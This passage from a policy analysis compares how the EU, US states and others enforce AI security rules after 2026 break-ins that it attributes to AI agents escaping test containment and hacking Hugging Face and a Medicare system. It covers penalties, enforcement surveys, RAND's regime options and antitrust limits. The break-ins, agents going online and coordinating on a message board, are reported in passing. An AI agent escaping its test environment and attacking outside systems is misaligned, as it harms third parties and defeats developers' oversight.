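The dates of California's investigation and subpoena come from Dempsey, and the date of the procedural rules comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. California went from subpoena to lawsuit in 47 days. The Commission had not opened a formal case nearly five months after the attack, and if it waits until January, about six months will have passed. The comparison somewhat favours California, because a lawsuit contains allegations the state still has to prove, while the Commission must reach its own findings before it can impose a fine.

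### Why states used consumer law

The three state AI laws probably don't require developers to report a breach like Hugging Face's, and none of the 15 states that signed the letter has one of those laws. But every state has a consumer-protection law, and attorneys general already have investigators and court precedents for using it. These laws usually ban unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms, so they can cover products newer than the laws themselves.

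The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) comes from the office's consumer division. The letter from the 15 states also mentions data-privacy laws, but the subpoena cites none. Privacy law becomes useful if investigators find that agents took personal data.

Consumer law fits the breach imperfectly. Hugging Face was the victim of an attack and had not bought a faulty product from OpenAI. To sue for deception, a state has to show that OpenAI misled the public, for example about how safely it tests models. A deception claim would be hard to make against a developer that broke into another company but had never promised anything about its tests. California's lawsuit adds a public nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on a false promise.

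### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a multi-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding. The order can't repeal state laws, though Congress can override them and courts can strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

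A federal override aimed at AI laws could cancel California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act while leaving a general ban on deception in place, which gives attorneys general another reason to use consumer law. But if the override barred states from regulating how companies develop AI, OpenAI could argue that a court order restricting its tests counted as such regulation, even if the lawsuit relied on a consumer statute.

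The politics are less predictable than the order suggests, because a broad override would take power from officials in the president's own party. All 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, said that states "have to act to protect their consumers".

Federal law could replace some of the powers states lost. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has also opened an investigation, according to Dempsey. But if Congress removed state powers before giving a federal agency equivalent ones, a company could face less enforcement than it does now.

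### How large the penalties are

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a large developer, the maximum equals about 11 days of revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times New York's fine.

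| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it at Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | 8 minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| California unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | About 1 second |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
| EU data protection law | 4% of turnover for the most serious violations | 15 days |
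| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | 22 days |

The percentages make the EU laws look somewhat harsher than they are for a fast-growing company. If turnover triples in a year, 3% of the previous year's turnover is 1% of the current year's. The Commission must also set a fine in proportion to the violation, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce, cancel or increase it.

Penalties under California's unfair competition law could be unexpectedly large. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so it takes at least 400 violations to reach $1 million, but a judge might count a misleading statement once for each person it reached. A statement that reached a million people could then carry a maximum penalty of $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the count and rarely go near the theoretical limit.

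How well a penalty deters depends on its likelihood as well as its size. Suppose better containment would cost a developer $50 million, and skipping it carries a 10% chance of a fine. The fine would have to exceed $500 million for skipping containment to cost more on average. New York's $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would be far less than the $50 million saved.

### What else deters a developer

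Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, about eight weeks without European sales would cost as much as the maximum fine. Blocking sales would also harm European hospitals and banks that depended on the model, which makes the Commission less likely to do it and the threat less credible. A narrower restriction, such as blocking new customers until the developer fixes its test environment, would do less damage, so the threat might be more credible.

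Bad publicity worked faster than any regulator in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI stopped using the internal model on 25 July, before the AI Office had its powers and before any state had written to the company. The breach also led OpenAI to slow the release of its own model, according to Solender and Curi. But publicity depends on somebody discovering and disclosing the breach, so it had no effect on the Medicare intrusion during the 98 days when the public didn't know about it.

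Customers can also switch to a competitor, and governments can make a good security record a condition of their contracts without passing a new law. The threat of losing business is weaker when most rivals have the same problem. If a bank left OpenAI because of a break-in, its alternatives would include Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have disclosed or confirmed break-ins of their own.

### Several authorities investigating one event

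Each investigation takes up the company's time, including that of the engineers who should be repairing the barriers. Authorities may also make conflicting demands. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to suspend advanced hacking tests, while the European Commission lists hacking among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. OpenAI can hardly assess that risk without testing for it. It could satisfy both by showing that its new test environment is secure, but the authorities might want different evidence.

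Having several investigations also protects the public if one of them fails. The Commission could lose on the research exemption, and California could fail to prove deception. If three authorities each had an independent 30% chance of winning a useful remedy, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The true figure is probably lower because the authorities rely on much of the same evidence, which OpenAI controls. But their legal arguments differ enough that one authority could lose its case and another still win.

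States have already found a way to reduce the duplication. In an earlier inquiry into subjects such as advertising and user engagement, New York served a single subpoena on OpenAI for 42 states on 12 June (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026; Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The states could do the same for security breaches, with one office collecting the records and each state deciding for itself whether to sue.

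Sharing evidence across the Atlantic is harder because EU rules limit the Commission's disclosure of business secrets. The Commission could still agree with US investigators on a common timeline format and list of records, so that a company could prepare the evidence once and send it to each authority separately.

### Cooperation before fines

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice of tool and says that in one important way nothing changed when its powers began. The office may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough.

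There are good reasons to let companies explain and fix problems before penalising them. There is no agreed containment standard, so a developer can honestly misjudge what the law requires. Engineers can explain in an afternoon a fault that lawyers would spend weeks describing in writing. Fining companies immediately for each problem they find would also discourage them from searching their old records. The older US regimes that RAND studied usually gave companies time to fix problems before imposing penalties.

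But the AI Office had already tried dialogue for a year, starting in August 2025, and the summer's break-ins happened anyway. When they did, the documents that the companies volunteered weren't good enough. Outsiders can't judge whether the talks improved security, because the Commission doesn't publish what developers agreed to change. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said some developers received no security request in August because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them. The companies it talks to most may therefore have the fewest formal records.

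Christoph warns that if early dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them. The year of talks suggests that such talks need a deadline and a result that somebody can check. It doesn't prove that fines would have prevented the break-ins, since OpenAI's leaders did not know that agents were getting out.

The Act already provides a way to do this. The AI Office could give a developer 60 days to offer specific commitments, then make those commitments binding and publish a short version of them. It could reduce fines for developers that disclose a breach promptly, and keep the largest penalties for those that hide a breach, mislead investigators or let the same fault cause a second breach.

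## Choosing which gap to close first

Governments can't close every gap at once, partly because the same few specialists would have to write the standards, inspect the developers and help build the legal cases. Two surveys from autumn 2026 compare the gaps, one across countries and the other across parts of the US economy.

### Two surveys of the gaps

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, looked for public evidence of how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers checked 130 facts about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They then placed the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. They describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

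| Indicator | Dimension | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | Institutions and organisation | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | Monitoring, warning and response | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies | Cooperation and capacity building | More than half |
| Independent verification | Verification and compliance | More than 40% |
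| Managing agents' permissions and tracing their actions | Accountability | About one-third |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Verification and compliance | About one-quarter |
| Defining who is responsible for what | Accountability | About one-quarter |
| Controlling deployment and limiting permissions | Technical safety and evaluation | About one-fifth |

Institutions were the strongest dimension, while technical safety, verification and accountability were weaker. This is plausible because a government can publish a strategy or appoint a committee much faster than it can train people to test a model.

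The survey probably understates how well countries have prepared for AI security, because the researchers did not count general cybersecurity or data protection rules. France, Germany and Italy therefore got no credit for the incident reports that the EU's NIS2 Directive requires. A missing document also doesn't prove that a country lacks the arrangement. Each indicator has its own criteria for each tier, so some indicators may look weak only because the researchers set a higher bar. For laws, a country could reach the second tier with one binding rule on AI in a single industry and one investigation of an AI product. Given these limits, the conference was sensible not to rank the countries.

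*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US federal attention goes to the sectors most at risk. It uses 684 enacted or proposed federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model had classified how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors, and the paper compares the results with vulnerability ratings from the Delphi study of 272 experts.

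The security of AI systems was the most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents (49%), but only 73 of these (22%) described security measures in detail. Nine documents mentioned the risks of agents interacting with one another, and one covered them in detail.

Finance and health care had the largest mismatches between vulnerability and attention. For each risk, Hung and colleagues put a sector's vulnerability score *v*, which runs from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted *s*, the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

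mismatch = (*v* − 1) / 4 − *s*

For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. That rating is a score of 5, which counts as 1, so the mismatch is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

This measure can get worse when protection improves. If Congress passed a law against AI fraud that covered everyone and named no sector, bank customers would be safer. But the share of fraud documents mentioning finance would fall, and the mismatch would grow.

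Counting documents also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order, and even a detailed measure may not work in practice. The collection leaves out most general laws, including many that already govern banks and hospitals. Hung and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the mismatches as places to investigate. Neither survey measures how much closing a particular gap would improve security, so neither can identify a bottleneck without further evidence.

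### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues identified the four elements of a working regime in a study for RAND and also designed three model regimes for AI security in the United States.

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department power over developers of high-risk models. The computing power used in training would determine how strict the rules were. Developers in the top tier would have to defend against states, report continuously and let government teams try to break in. Fines could start at $100,000 for late reports and at $10 million for systemic failures, and the institute could suspend training.
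- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers would need a certificate before federal agencies could use their models. An accredited assessor would test their security, and they would have to renew the certificate after a set period, such as two years.
- **Industry certification.** Developers would set up a consortium to write standards, accredit auditors and keep a public register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions.

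The fourth option is voluntary collaboration, with no binding regime. The government would help developers write standards, share intelligence about attackers, test their defences and vet staff in sensitive jobs.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
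| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are predictions based on each design, not measurements of results. The main argument is that a regime companies can refuse to join has to keep its demands modest. An official review supports this, finding that the electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised best practice.

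The high rating for government-enforced standards depends on the regulator having enough staff and keeping its legal powers. The US health-records regime had binding rules but at one point only 60 investigators, and Congress let the chemical-plant regime expire. A law with an underfunded regulator might achieve less than a well-run certification scheme that agencies require.

The burden ratings are less certain than the table suggests. The study's summary rates the burden of industry certification as low, but its detailed comparison rates it as moderate, the same as federal authorisation. Voluntary collaboration appears to impose a low burden only because the rating covers developers alone. It would not include, for example, the work Hugging Face had to do to investigate a break-in and replace its credentials.

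The options also differ in which models they cover. Authorisation for federal use would apply to models that agencies use, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Government-enforced standards could cover such a model, because their tiers depend on training, not release. But all three regimes predate the 2026 break-ins and focus on theft, misuse and tampering, so lawmakers would have to add a duty to contain agents during tests.

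Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one option for every case. They say that policymakers who expect catastrophic harm have a good reason to choose government-led rules, while those who expect less may prefer a lighter regime. Governments can also combine options. The White House could introduce federal authorisation through existing purchasing rules while Congress debated a law. That could save a lot of time, since Hung and colleagues found that measures took up to 664 days to go from proposal to enactment.

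### What specialists would do first

Gekker and colleagues asked specialists to rank individual projects, which range from building secure hardware to writing guidance. They started with a list of about 60 ideas from five interviews and their own research. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored the importance of each idea from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing projects with the same aim.

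They then calculated cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The importance scores were converted from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before being averaged, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | 46.89 | 0.18 |
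| Government sharing of threat intelligence with developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Public hub of AI security guidance and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy, which might commit the government to sanctions if another state stole model weights, ranked first for importance, but its lead was tiny and depended on very few people. Participants could skip projects, and the published average is possible only if nine people scored deterrence and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh.

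The experts thought the guidance hub far less important than deterrence, but it ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it would be easy to build and few others were working on anything similar. The published scores imply that effort multiplied by competition was nearly 70 times greater for deterrence than for the hub.

Auditing protocols are the more interesting result because they ranked second for cost-effectiveness but eighth for importance. The framework for managing agents' risks also ranked higher for cost-effectiveness (fifth) than for importance (eleventh). Irregular, which employs three of the authors, sells such audits, and the paper discloses that several recommendations could expand the firm's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but a similar ranking by people with no stake in auditing would be more convincing.

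The formula also scores each project separately, although some depend on others. An auditing protocol is worth much less if no standard exists for auditors to apply. A government that funded projects in order of score could pay for one before the project it depends on is finished.

### Competing proposals for reform

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

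The plan resembles RAND's government-enforced regime and would start before release, when the AI Act's coverage is uncertain. It would still depend on information getting out of the company. A regulator with the power to block training could have stopped the runs in which OpenAI's agents first got online in May, but only if somebody had reported the agents' message board. Evaluators inside the company might have reported it.

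David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that an established company wants rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, since it takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half its revenue.

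Whether the law would protect Anthropic in this way depends on whom it covers. A threshold based on revenue or computing power could exempt the start-up. New York, for example, applies its large-developer duties only above a $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators could also test the accusation by checking whether the detailed requirements match what Anthropic already does. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the text closely, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea.

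Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They therefore call for institutional reform, and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

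In AI security, resilience includes a potential victim's ability to notice an attack, limit the damage and recover. Services Australia, for example, could respond faster to warnings like the one about the Medicare intrusion without hiring any AI specialists. Better defences also work against attacks that use stolen models or models from developers that no domestic regulator can reach. However, thousands of organisations would have to make these improvements, and a hospital's defences can't stop a spy from copying a developer's model weights.

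Some of the pressure for reform comes from the cost of following overlapping rules. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) argue that AI tools can reduce this "harmonization tax", particularly where rules are burdensome or duplicate each other. Most of the savings would not require the most advanced agents. On this view, governments should still write better cybersecurity rules, but making them consistent has become less urgent.

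This argument is persuasive for paperwork. After a break-in, a tool could use one set of facts to draft separate reports for California, New York and the EU, and track each deadline. It can't resolve a conflict between governments' demands, such as those the US and Europe have made of OpenAI over advanced hacking tests. Easier drafting could also lead companies to send regulators longer documents, which would help little if officials were already struggling to read the ones they receive.

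### How antitrust law limits joint action

Developers could try to close some gaps together without waiting for a law, but US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if the motive is good. A developer may delay a dangerous model on its own. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay theirs together, a court could find the agreement illegal because customers would lose the benefit of competition between them.

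Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers can therefore usually warn one another about an attack if they leave out prices and product plans. Companies may also generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A shared security standard carries an intermediate risk because large developers could write it to exclude a rival.

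Antitrust limits are already causing disputes. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

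Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Developers could misuse an exemption to discuss release dates or divide up customers. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to change, but it would not stop customers from suing.

Antitrust risk makes industry certification less attractive than RAND's ratings suggest. A consortium that refused to certify a competitor might have to defend the decision in court, so its members would have another reason to keep the standards loose. Government-enforced standards largely avoid this problem because developers would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.

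### A worked assessment of the EU and California

RAND's four elements can help decide which gap to close first. The ratings below are judgements of how well each regime could protect advanced models and contain agents in early December 2026.

| Element | EU rules for general-purpose models | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Partial: strong powers, but 71 enforcement staff who also have other duties | Partial: an experienced attorney general, but an emergency office that can't widen the definition of an incident |
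| Security requirements | Weak: coverage of unreleased models in dispute, and developers set their own security goals | Partial: internal use covered, but only for catastrophic risks and under the developer's own framework |
| Compliance verification | Partial: wide inspection powers, little public evidence of their use | Weak: outside audits optional, and short incident reports with narrow triggers |
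| Enforcement | Partial: large fines, but no formal case yet | Partial: fines up to $1 million, and broader consumer law as an alternative |

In the EU, unclear security requirements are probably the main bottleneck. The AI Office can demand documents and inspect servers, but its officials have no agreed test for containment and can't be sure that the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. More inspectors would face the same uncertainty. The first step should therefore be guidance on which tests the Act covers and what barriers they need, followed by more staff to check those barriers.

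This judgement could be wrong. Suppose the EU has 10 developers to supervise, and the current rules are clear enough for officials to reach a firm conclusion about three of them. Staff can examine five developers a year in the first case below, and only two in the second.

| | Requirements are the bottleneck | Staff are the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Developers the rules allow officials to judge | 3 | 3 |
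| Developers the staff can examine in a year | 5 | 2 |
| Firm conclusions now | 3 | 2 |
| Firm conclusions if the rules become clear for all 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Firm conclusions if the number of staff doubles | 3 | 3 |

If staff are the bottleneck, clearer rules achieve nothing until the office hires more people. How the Commission has handled the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic could help show whether staffing or unclear rules are the bigger problem. The office needs more staff if officials haven't had time to read the replies, and clearer requirements if they have read them but can't tell whether the companies broke the law. The Commission could publish how many replies it has received and how many it has finished assessing.

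Verification looks like the main bottleneck in California. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the state has no regular way to find out when they don't. Suppose developers have made 20 checkable promises about containment and broken four. Without inspections, officials may learn of none of these failures. With audits that catch half of them, officials would learn of two. California should therefore start by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has.

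The Hugging Face breach is evidence against this judgement. California knew about the breach and still relied mainly on consumer law when it sued OpenAI, which suggests that SB 53's requirements are too narrow. But this case was unusual because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the breach public. The public learned of the Medicare intrusion only after 98 days. Officials usually can't count on a company or journalist to do the checking.

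If weak requirements are the bottleneck in California, mandatory audits would come too early, because auditors might find that every developer had followed a framework with almost no commitments on containment. In that case, the legislature should set minimum security measures before requiring audits.

Both regimes can limit the harm from guessing wrong about which gap to close first by starting slow work early. Recruiting specialists can take a year and writing a standard several years, so the Commission should do both at the same time. It could also publish guidance now, asking developers to confirm before each test that agents can't reach an outside address. Existing staff could inspect the records, so the checks would be useful whichever step is the bottleneck.
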